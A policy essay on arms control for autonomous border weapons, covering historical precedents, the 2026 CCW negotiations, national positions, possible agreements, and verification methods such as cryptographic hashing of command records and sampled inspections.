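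A government that plans to seize territory quickly has less reason to agree, since surprise and speed may be worth a great deal to it. NATO's planners fear that Russia is such a government, and Russia says much the same about NATO. A wrong belief about the other side can be enough to spoil an agreement. If Estonia is willing to keep humans making the decisions but thinks there is only a 30% chance that Russia will, then on these numbers Estonia should delegate them to autonomous systems, even if Russia's real preferences are identical to its own.

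### Warships, 1972

In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low near an American aircraft carrier and then crashed into the sea, killing its crew. Ships of both navies also aimed their guns at each other for practice, and a captain whose ship was targeted had no good way to tell practice from the start of an attack.

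In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea agreement. It required ships to keep clear of the other side's formations and banned simulated attacks, including aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Each navy had to signal its manoeuvres and normally give three to five days' notice of any activity at sea that would endanger ships or aircraft. The Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans refused, so the agreement has none. It did not limit the number of ships or weapons either side could have.

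Naval officers from both countries met every year to go through the complaints, usually without publicity. David Winkler's history *Cold War at Sea* (2000) describes how the arrangement lasted through periods of high tension, including the years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the 1983 shooting down of a Korean airliner. Incidents continued, but serious ones became rarer.

The agreement had several advantages that a border accord could copy. It had only two parties, a captain could see most violations from the bridge, and neither navy had to give up anything it needed in a war. The captains also risked their own ships in a collision, but this advantage would be weaker today because uncrewed boats have nobody aboard to fear one. CNAS suggests similar rules for how autonomous vessels behave near other ships, because a rival can observe the behaviour without seeing the software.

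The agreement worked less well where the two countries disagreed about whose waters they were in. In February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The American ships were asserting a right of passage through waters the Soviet Union claimed, and the agreement was written for the high seas. The two sides of a contested land border also often disagree about where the line runs.

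### Landmines, 1997

In 1996 the members of the CCW tightened their rules on landmines but could not agree to ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, where it relied on mines to slow any invasion from the North. The other delegations refused, and the United States did not join the 122 states that signed in December 1997. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out.

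The mine ban worked better than its critics expected. Its members destroyed more than 50 million stored mines, and the legal trade almost ended. It even affected the United States, which decided in 2014 to stop using the mines outside Korea. Later presidents changed that policy back and forth, and the United States sent some mines to Ukraine in 2024. In 2022 CNAS still counted the ban as a success and credited its simple rule, because a complete ban is easier to keep than a rule that allows a weapon only in certain circumstances.

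The members that bordered Russia had agreed to keep the ban even though Russia had not joined it, and five of them decided to leave after Russia invaded Ukraine. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed, partly because it feared that the stigma against the banned weapons would weaken everywhere if more countries left. Russia's neighbours therefore did not all make the same choice, but the ban was hardest to keep where Russia was the likely enemy.

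### Nuclear weapons, 2024

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It is the only joint statement in which the American and Chinese leaders have reserved a military decision for people. It covers a whole decision at the highest level rather than a single shot, and a rule on autonomous border defence would have to do the same.

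They could agree largely because neither wanted to do what they ruled out. A leader who let a machine launch nuclear weapons would gain very little and could lose everything, including control of the country's arsenal. In the game, delegating alone was worth less than 3 to each of them.

The Lima statement is also vague. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, finds no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice. The United States, Britain and France have used a broader formula, which keeps people involved in actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, while the Lima statement mentions only the decision. A president who launches because of an unchecked software report of incoming missiles would arguably comply with it.

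The change of government in Washington has at least not ended the US commitment to keep a human in the loop. In May 2026 the Trump administration repeated that it would do so in all cases. Russia said the same year that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft treaty to be ready that year (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

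The review conference began with a dispute over speaking rights. Russia complained that the European Union, an observer, had used its speaking time to attack Russia over Ukraine. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks*, Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", with a guarantee that the session would stop if any state objected. Two smaller CCW meetings the week before had ended without adopting an agenda because of the same dispute. It also forced the review conference to cancel some formal meetings, according to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report.

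The fullest account of the last night is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Most states had backed Schialer's approach early in the week. By Thursday evening all its main terms were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. On Friday night the majority gradually gave up the word "protocol", meaning a binding addition to the convention. At about two in the morning the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both were out of the draft.

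The conference told the group of government experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether the instrument is legally binding only after the group has drafted it, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The group's previous mandate, quoted in a United Nations report (2025), was to "consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument. Moving from drafting parts of an agreement to drafting the agreement itself is real but small progress after more than ten years, and any of the 128 members can still block the text or its legal force.

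Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told AFP that the next two years should establish which weapons the laws of war forbid and which they allow under regulation (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Because that agenda is about types of weapon, it might not cover the 30-day border order. States concerned about such orders would need to raise them when the group meets in 2027, before the outline of the text is settled.

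### What each government says it wants

The United States prefers voluntary norms and says the existing laws of war are adequate. In a 2018 paper for the CCW, it argued that autonomous functions can make attacks more accurate and spare civilians, in which case a broad ban would lead to more deaths. That argument is somewhat persuasive for a weapon that can recognise a tank better than a tired gunner. It applies less to a month-long authorisation, where the main danger is that the commander did not foresee what would happen.

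American policy has also hardened. In 2023 the United States voted for the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. In October 2026 only the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against a resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee that called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations", while 163 states voted in favour and nine abstained. The previous year's resolution, 80/57, had called only for work "with a view to future negotiations". These resolutions are not binding, but they make it hard to argue that only a few activists want a treaty.

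Russia also says that existing law is enough. It wants any agreement to balance humanitarian concerns against the needs of defence, and it insists on consensus. In a 2024 submission to the UN, summarised by the Arms Control Association, Russia called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and said that the person who decides to use force is responsible for it. But it rejected "meaningful human control" and several similar phrases because international law does not clearly define them. The objection is fair, but Russia has not offered a clearer standard that would constrain it. Hiebert recalls a Russian diplomat telling a 2023 UN debate that many delegations put human control first, but that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different".

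China's position is less clear. It has supported a ban in principle since 2018, but only on a very narrow class of weapons. A paper it gave the CCW in 2022 described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout their operation, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would cover almost nothing, and it would certainly not cover an autonomous border defence that people could switch off. Hiebert calls this strategically ambiguous. China's arms-control white paper of November 2025 says that people must bear ultimate responsibility and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control, but does not define "relevant".

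Ukraine is short of soldiers and faces Russian jamming, and it has stronger reasons than most countries to want both autonomous weapons and limits on them. In 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then its minister for digital transformation, called fully autonomous drones "a logical and inevitable next step". In September 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky told the UN General Assembly that the world needed rules on AI in weapons as urgently as it needed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. These statements are consistent if Ukraine wants limits that also apply to Russia. Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic states abstained when the Assembly voted on a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024. The resolution also set up consultations outside the CCW, which some governments disliked, so abstaining did not necessarily mean opposing rules.

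The seven states that proposed negotiations, and most of the others at the conference, argue that the people who wrote the laws of war did not have automated targeting in mind. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). None of the seven borders Russia or faces an obvious risk of invasion by a neighbour, so they risk little by accepting limits on autonomous weapons. That doesn't make them wrong, but it may explain why their argument persuades Poland less than Austria.

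Many countries support a treaty, but the count depends on how support is defined. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) lists 130 countries that favour binding rules in general. At the conference, the coalition counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that during one week in March 2026 the number of countries ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft rose from over 40 to over 70, after a group of African states joined.

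The ICRC wants a new protocol because these weapons are already spreading, according to its paper for the conference, *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*. The ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general jointly appealed for binding rules in August. After the conference, the ICRC said it regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

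### A Coruña

Since 2023, governments have also held less formal summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where countries can endorse non-binding statements of good practice. China endorsed the first statement, in The Hague. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not.

At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the resulting document. The United States, China, Russia and Israel did not sign. According to Hiebert, the document was meant to put the earlier principles into practice, and drew on an expert report that recommended human responsibility at every stage of a system's life and a ban on AI authorising nuclear strikes.

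Signing would have placed little burden on these governments, since nobody could have enforced the document, so the refusals show that the major powers had little interest that winter in even appearing to accept limits. They are weaker evidence about a narrower deal, because a government may reject a long list of principles and still want to know whether a rival's guns across the border are in automatic mode.

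### Four routes

A CCW treaty would have the best membership, because the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Ukraine would all take part in the talks. But each of them can block it, and the convention's last new protocol dates from 2003. A majority of members, or 65, could get round part of this problem by calling a conference to negotiate a protocol under Article 8 of the convention. Stop Killer Robots counted 66 members ready to negotiate on the basis of the existing draft, though some may not want to do so against Russian and American opposition. Article 8 also says that such a conference adopts protocols "in the same manner" as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia could therefore argue that it still had a veto.

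Willing states could instead leave the CCW and write their own treaty, as they did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Wan, Tefera and colleagues recommend this in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*. They attribute the success of the cluster munitions talks to an aim agreed beforehand, a two-year deadline, the option to vote and the presence of civil society groups. The resulting ban has 111 members and has made the weapons more embarrassing to use. But Russia, China and the United States stayed out, and Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war.

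Such a treaty would require Estonia to keep human decision-making on its border with Russia, while Russia would not be bound to do the same. Estonia would probably refuse to join, or leave in a crisis. The treaty could still help on borders where both neighbours joined, and it could settle definitions that larger powers might later adopt. A clause that released a member whose neighbour attacked with prohibited weapons would make joining less risky. Britain, France and the Soviet Union attached a similar condition when they accepted the 1925 ban on using poison gas.

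Two rivals can agree on more complicated rules than 128 states can. CNAS points out that most of the intricate arms-control treaties of the Cold War had only two parties and applied in peacetime. In July 2026, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute urged the United States and China to begin a practical dialogue on military AI (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). The two countries could build on the Lima statement by extending it to the information that reaches a president, or by agreeing that only a head of government may authorise an attack on the other's territory. Relations between the United States and Russia look less promising, since their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

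An accord on a single border would be the most modest of the four, and probably the most useful where machines are in charge of a border. Each side would promise that no weapon fires across the line unless its government has approved that strike. Duty officers on the two sides would have a direct line to each other. Each army would warn the other before switching a zone to automatic fire and say roughly where the zone was. Both sides could still shoot down drones over their own territory as fast as they liked. A side that handed decisions to machines while the other did not would gain little under this rule, so the accord is more likely than a ban on autonomous weapons to be an assurance game, in which each side prefers to comply as long as the other does.

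Some border agreements have held even when fighting broke out. China and India agreed in 1996 that their troops would not open fire within two kilometres of the disputed line between them. In June 2020 soldiers fought at night in the Galwan valley, and at least 24 died, by the two governments' own counts. They fought with clubs and stones, and nobody fired a gun. The rule did not prevent the clash, but it probably kept artillery out of it. An autonomous gun with standing authorisation to fire would have held its fire only if someone had programmed it to.

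The two Koreas had less success. In 2018 they agreed to no-fly zones along their border, stopped live-fire exercises near it and removed some guard posts. In November 2023, after the North launched a spy satellite, the South suspended the no-fly zone on its side so that its aircraft could watch the North again. The North then abandoned the whole agreement and put soldiers and weapons back at its posts. The no-fly zone had reduced the South's ability to see an attack coming, which is hard for a country that fears one to accept. An accord on autonomous weapons should therefore leave both sides free to watch each other.

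Hotlines are cheap and can work between enemies. Norway kept a direct line between its military headquarters and Russia's Northern Fleet after the invasion of Ukraine, and officers kept testing it regularly. But a hotline depends on the other side answering and telling the truth. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to take the American defence secretary's call. In Syria in February 2018, American officers used their line to ask Russia about a column of fighters attacking an American position. The Russians said the men were not theirs, and American aircraft killed many of them, including Russian mercenaries. A hotline is also of limited use if autonomous systems finish fighting before anyone answers, so it needs a rule that makes them wait.

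Giving notice of activation has a military disadvantage, because an enemy would learn when the defence was most alert and could infer when it wasn't. The army could reduce this disadvantage by announcing a long period in advance and changing the details within it. Notice would also make the neighbour less likely to mistake a routine switch to automatic fire for preparations to attack, and would let it keep its own patrols and fishermen away. CCW members already accept something similar for certain minefields, which they must mark and guard to keep civilians out.

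Russia seems very unlikely to sign such an accord with Estonia or Latvia while the war in Ukraine continues. Estonia could start anyway, by announcing that none of its machines will fire across the border without a decision by its government. It would give up little by doing so if it never wanted such strikes to be automatic. Russia might not believe the announcement and would look for a way to check it.

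## How could each side check that the other complies?

Russia would find it hard to check an Estonian promise that no machine will fire across the border without a government decision. Russian satellites can photograph the launchers, and Russian receivers can pick up some of the signals that reach them, but a launcher looks the same whether or not it needs a minister's approval to fire.

### The same drone with different software

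Arms inspectors have often had something physical to measure. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union had to destroy its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. As Fujimoto and Benz recount, inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads.

An autonomous drone may not differ physically from a remotely controlled one. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned that making a remotely controlled weapon autonomous could be as simple as flipping a switch in its software. They were writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that wants a ban on autonomous weapons.

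Inspectors could read the software, but few armies would let them, since a rival could learn from the code how the weapon recognises targets and therefore how to fool it. A clean inspection result would also go out of date quickly. CNAS points out that an army could update its software as soon as the inspectors left, far more easily than it could build more missiles.

Compliance is easier to check when the ban covers something visible. Inspectors can see whether an uncrewed aircraft has a bomb bay or attachment points for missiles, so a ban on all armed drones would be fairly easy to verify. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, thinks such a ban would be best for security but is no longer realistic, because around 40 countries already own armed drones.

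Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, proposed inspecting only part of the weapon. Inspectors would read the code that releases the missile and trace where its commands can come from, but would not see the operating system or most other parts. If only the operator's console can send the command to fire, the drone passes inspection. Mittelsteadt admits that many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide up this way. On the river, the method would also miss much of the problem, because software may still write the list of targets shown on a console that only a person can operate.

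### Proving human control afterwards

Gubrud and Altmann propose that an army prove after an attack that a person controlled it, rather than try to prove that the weapon has no autonomous mode. The army can do this without showing anybody its software.

The scheme relies on cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. In Mittelsteadt's example, the Book of Genesis, nearly 40,000 words, becomes 64 characters. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file, so someone who holds only the hash knows nothing about the file but can tell later whether anyone has altered it.

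For a drone that fires a missile, the scheme would work roughly like this:

1. The operator and the commander unlock the console with physical keys that carry their identity codes.
2. A recorder stores what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls, from just before the choice of target until just after the order to fire. The army keeps this record.
3. A "glass box" at the console, so called because its design is public, calculates a hash of the record and adds the time.
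4. The drone fires. A second glass box on board detects the launch, notes the time, and hashes the drone's own data.
5. The console sends its hash to the drone, where the second box stores a copy.
6. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes on regular visits, or the army sends them over a secure line.
7. Months later, the organisation picks an attack, asks for the original record, and calculates the hash again. If the two hashes match, nobody has changed the record since.

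The two boxes can also be checked against each other. If the console's time is not earlier than the drone's, the operator's command cannot have caused the shot. The copy on the drone shows that the link between the console and the drone was working.

Altmann expects the organisation to wait until a record no longer matters to the fighting, which could take months but probably not much more than a year. It could choose records at random or ask for a particular one if it had doubts. The ban would exempt defences such as Phalanx, but Gubrud and Altmann wanted even these to hold fire for as long as was safe, in case a person had time to decide.

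A drone that destroys itself in the attack cannot bring its glass box home, so it would have to send its data to the control station beforehand, and jamming may cut the link in the last few hundred metres. This problem affects many weapons, since Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million drones and many of them fly only once. Altmann thinks the scheme would cost little compared with developing the weapons, and notes that armies already routinely record remote attacks. That is probably right for a large drone with a permanent ground station, but less obvious for a drone that costs a few hundred dollars and a pilot who works from a cellar. Altmann's list of unfinished work includes testing the glass boxes, writing rules for weapons that destroy themselves, and systematically studying how to cheat.

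### How many records to open

Nobody could examine every record from a long war, so the treaty organisation would mostly rely on samples. Suppose 2% of an army's engagements had no human control. The chance that 100 random records include at least one violation is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Checking 149 records would raise the chance to 95%.

A sample of 100 records works about as well for a log of 50,000 engagements as for one of 5,000, but detecting rare violations takes far larger samples. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) applies the same formula to data centres and finds that if 0.1% of records are false, an auditor needs 3,200 checks to detect this with 96% confidence. If one unauthorised strike across the border were hidden among 6,000 records, a sample of 100 would have less than a 2% chance of including it, so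 the neighbour would need the right to name that strike and demand its record.

Inspectors also have to recognise the violations they see. If they recognised only half, the chance of finding at least one violation in 100 checks would fall from 87% to 63%. They could easily miss violations, because an officer who approves a list without reading it leaves a record much like a careful officer's, although the video would show how long the officer took.

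All these figures hold only if the log is complete. Suppose an army makes 5,000 attacks and leaves the 100 autonomous ones out of its log. The other 4,900 records are genuine, and inspectors could open every one without finding anything wrong.

The best test of whether the log is complete is probably to check it against a list of strikes from the side under fire, which knows roughly when and where it was hit. The organisation would look for a record of each strike. If the log lacked 2% of the strikes, checking 100 would again have an 87% chance of revealing a gap. The attacker could not add the missing records afterwards, because the organisation would already hold the log's hashes. But the side under fire might invent strikes, so each claim would need support from wreckage, witnesses or satellite pictures.

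Inspectors could also compare the number of missiles an army issued to a unit with the number of launches in its log. Gubrud and Altmann propose that armies register every remotely operated weapon with the treaty organisation. Registration would make such counts possible but would not reveal weapons that an army never registered.

Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests examining crashed drones. If a drone has no means of receiving commands, that is strong evidence that it was autonomous, although it may only have flown a preset route to a fixed target. If it lacks a specialised AI chip, it was probably not autonomous, though Mittelsteadt notes that an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone. Military drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves to prevent examination.

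Altmann and Kallenborn would both look for reactions too fast for a person to have decided on. If a battery with five operators engages fifty drones in ten seconds, nobody considered the drones one at a time. Altmann adds another possible sign, a swarm splitting into more independent groups than any plausible number of operators could steer. Speed is weaker evidence where the rules allow some automatic fire, since the battery may have been defending itself as permitted.

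### Who is running the campaign?

A complete and honest log of shots would not show who decided to move the reserve or extend the zone. Gubrud and Altmann thought their measures were enough for weapons aimed at people and nonstrategic military targets, but said "issues of strategic concern" might need stronger ones.

Governments have so far addressed human control of military command mainly through declarations, such as those by the United States, China and Russia on nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot confirm that leaders keep to these declarations, and CNAS expects that an adversary could not observe limits on AI in nuclear command.

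*Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, considers how to verify limits on decision-support software. It says that inspectors of intangible technology usually need spot checks and risk assessments instead of the strict accounting that works for nuclear material. It cites a group of experts on biological weapons who examined 21 possible measures and concluded that some would work better in combination. For a system defending a border, five signs seem worth combining.

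| Sign | What it would show | Cost in secrecy | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in command posts | Whether enough people are present to make the decisions | The size and location of headquarters | People can sit at screens and approve everything |
| Control links | Whether messages from headquarters precede the machines' moves | Radio habits, which help an enemy find headquarters | Software can send messages too, and cables are hard to monitor |
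| Observed exercises | Whether officers change or reject the software's plans | Tactics and part of the defence plan | The army can rehearse the disagreements |
| Records of renewed authorisations | That an officer signed particular limits at a particular time | Little, if the army hands over only hashes | The officer may not have read what software wrote |
| Behaviour when the link fails | What the machines do without people | What an enemy would gain by jamming | Software can behave differently during a test |

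Inspectors can count the officers at headquarters to test an army's claim that people make the decisions. If ten sectors each need an officer on duty day and night, headquarters needs about 42 officers. If inspectors found only six, they would know that there were too few people to make the decisions as the army claimed. Finding 42 would not prove the claim, because the officers could be on duty without making the decisions.

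Armies already listen to each other's radios, so monitoring control links needs no treaty. A listener who cannot read the messages can still record when they are sent. If uncrewed launchers change position all night, each time in response to something the enemy has just done, and the listener detects no messages to them, software is probably moving them. The main innocent explanation would be that people are sending the orders through a buried cable.

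Observers would learn more from exercises if they could introduce a surprise. Halfway through, they might announce that refugees are crossing at the northern ford, or that a ceasefire began at noon. They would then see whether anybody at headquarters knew how to change the machines' orders, and how long it took. An army could rehearse for this too, but it would have to train its officers to change the machines' orders, which is the ability the observers are checking for.

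The records of renewal could follow a model designed for nuclear weapons. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a log in which each entry about a warhead includes the hash of the entry before it, so nobody can change or remove an old entry without breaking the chain. An army on the river could hash each authorisation as the officer signed it and give the hash to its neighbour at once. The neighbour could count the 100 or so hashes that arrived each month. A missing one would mean that the machines had either fallen back to a narrower task or were operating without permission. From time to time the neighbour could ask to see part of an old entry, such as the time and the officer's identity code, while the rest stayed secret.

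Perry's system can also show that a hidden record obeys a rule, using a mathematical method called a zero-knowledge proof. An army could prove that an authorisation covered at most 50 kilometres and expired within 72 hours without revealing which stretch it covered. In tests, each proof took about 37 minutes to compute, which is too slow for individual decisions to fire but fast enough for a decision made every three days. The system combines American and Russian hash functions and stays secure as long as either one does. Its developers showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

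Part of the case for the warhead log does not apply to records of who renewed an authorisation. Perry expects both countries' internal warhead records to be accurate because a country that loses track of a warhead risks theft or unauthorised use. An army risks much less if it keeps careless records of authorisations.

Testing the machines with their communications link cut gives the most direct evidence of what they can do alone, but armies would probably resist this test more than any other check. They could also cheat by programming the machines to recognise the test and behave differently, as Volkswagen did with about 11 million diesel cars that ran more cleanly during emissions tests. In wartime, each side would run a more realistic version of the test by jamming the other's link.

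Combining signs raises the risk of false alarms. Suppose each of the five has a 50% chance of exposing a cheat and a 10% chance of wrongly implicating an honest army. At least one sign would then expose the cheat 97% of the time, but at least one would implicate the honest army 41% of the time. If inspectors act only when two or more signs point to cheating, the figures fall to 81% and 8%. The 50% and 10% are invented, and the calculation treats the signs as independent, whereas a competent cheat would prepare for all five together. Even so, inspectors should probably respond to one odd result with questions before making accusations.

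### What carries over from other work on AI

Much of the recent research on verifying AI concerns the largest models rather than military command. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks. Three use hardware: security features inside AI chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

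The hardware layers are meant for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. A gun's software can run on one small computer, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that power monitoring can detect large clusters of chips but cannot, by itself, distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies a finer measurement, the current that a single Nvidia processor draws. But even a perfect record of what a chip had computed would not show whether a general had considered the result.

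Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world to record hashes (digital fingerprints) of all the traffic, including anything the owner had not declared. An auditor could later pick any hash and ask for the data behind it. A similar device on the cables and antennas of a headquarters would hash every order that left the building, and inspectors could ask afterwards whether a particular order came from an officer's terminal or straight from the planning software. This would not cover orders sent from a second, hidden headquarters.

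Their design also avoids a weakness of the glass boxes, which is that both sides would have to trust them. A passive splitter in the optical fibre lets the owner see exactly what goes to the auditor, so neither side has to rely on a processor that the other might have tampered with. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

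Verification methods that rely on people need the least adaptation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that whistleblowers and interviews can test loosely defined commitments, while technical methods mostly test narrow claims. A commitment that officers will really make the decisions is very loosely defined. Interviewers could ask an officer why they renewed a particular authorisation, then compare the answer with the sealed record. But Baker and colleagues warn that such methods depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If only ten officers run a border, there are few potential whistleblowers, and the army can choose them all for their loyalty.

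### Would any of this survive a war?

An army might comply for years, then switch to full autonomy on the first day of a war. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, said that verification should detect any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side the benefit of it. The switch takes seconds, so opening a record a year later cannot meet that standard.

Gubrud and Altmann reply that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive development and testing, which would be difficult to hide. That argument is weaker than it was in 2013, because armies can now do more of the testing in simulation. A permitted counter-drone zone would also give them practice with much of the same software. A better reply is that an agreement should not leave a country helpless if its neighbour cheats, which is one reason to allow automatic defence against incoming drones.

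The neighbour can also partly check the rule against firing across the border without government approval, because it will notice the explosion. It would still need to know whether a government approved the strike beforehand. The government could hash the signed approval and lodge the hash with a third country before the weapon fired. A hash sent only before a strike might warn the enemy, so the government would send one every hour, nearly always of a blank form. Cankaya and colleagues take similar care with data centres, where the timing of messages can carry hidden information.

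An army could stage its approvals by having an officer on camera press the button whenever prompted. Doing this for single shots would lose the army some of the speed it wanted, because the machine has to wait for the officer. Staging the approval of plans would add almost no delay, because a general can sign a weekly plan in a minute, and the hash will be the same as if the general had studied it all day. Interviews and unrehearsed exercises are the best available checks for staged approvals, but neither is very strong.

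Inspectors will not get into a headquarters that is under fire. Altmann's scheme allows for this, since the army can send its hashes from a distance and release the records later. But armies may stop cooperating long before a war between them begins. Inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. An army might also refuse to release a video of an operator's screen, arguing that it shows how well its sensors work, which stays secret for as long as the sensors are in service. An agreement could set a date for release and treat a refusal as a violation. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors already work on a similar presumption.

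Rivals may trust each other too little to accept any of these checks. Wan and colleagues found that nearly 40% of 128 arms-control agreements from 1817 to 2021 had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Fujimoto and Benz compare military AI with biological weapons and expect software to be even harder to verify. Decades of talks on biological weapons have failed to produce a formal verification system, partly because so much of the technology also has civilian uses.

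States need verification because they don't trust each other, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections in 1987 while they were still enemies. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect some bans without any compliance measures, such as the one on blinding lasers, though few armies needed that weapon. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country may want its enemies to keep human control because it would fear their machines more than their officers. If so, a government might accept inspectors in its own headquarters to get inspectors into its neighbour's.

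### Building confidence without proof

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that reduce tension and the risk of escalation, such as giving notice of an exercise, setting up a hotline or publishing a policy. They differ from verification mainly in that the army chooses what to reveal and can withhold the rest, whereas under the Gubrud-Altmann scheme the treaty organisation chooses which record the army must show.

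Persi Paoli and colleagues recommend that governments publish their rules for decision-support software. A neighbour could then at least see who is supposed to decide what. According to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*, the document from the A Coruña summit recommends that militaries record how they make decisions when they use automated weapons. If an army keeps those records in its own files, they will help its country's courts more than neighbouring countries.

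The Vienna Document of 2011, which covers Russia as well as the NATO members on the eastern flank, is the most developed set of military confidence-building measures in Europe. *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) argues that states should draw on it for military AI. The thresholds would need to change, because the document requires 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 9,000 soldiers or 250 tanks, so 300 people could exercise with 5,000 drones without giving notice. States could instead require notice when an exercise involves a certain number of armed uncrewed systems, or whenever an army switches a zone to automatic fire.

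In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the forces gathering around Ukraine's borders, and Russia did not answer. The silence proved nothing, but it gave Ukraine one more reason to worry, so even a failed measure can provide some information.

Work on newer measures is at an early stage. The UN Secretary-General has asked an advisory board to study confidence-building measures during 2026 and 2027, according to UNIDIR (2026). UNIDIR has also discussed such measures for military AI with Tsinghua University in Beijing, which takes part in unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts.

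Altmann suggests using sealed records in this way before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. Suppose an Estonian gun destroys a Russian patrol vehicle after stray rounds land near the gun. Estonia could release the record the same night, and the intermediary could confirm that nobody had altered it. The Russian government would then have some evidence that the gun had responded to those rounds under an old authorisation, and that nobody in Tallinn had ordered an attack. Russia might not believe this, and Estonia could withhold a record that made it look bad.

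Estonia could start building a verification system without Russia's agreement. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommends building an incomplete system early, so that states can close its gaps quickly if they later find the political will. Starting early is particularly useful for sealed records, because an army can open an old record later but cannot go back and seal one it never made.
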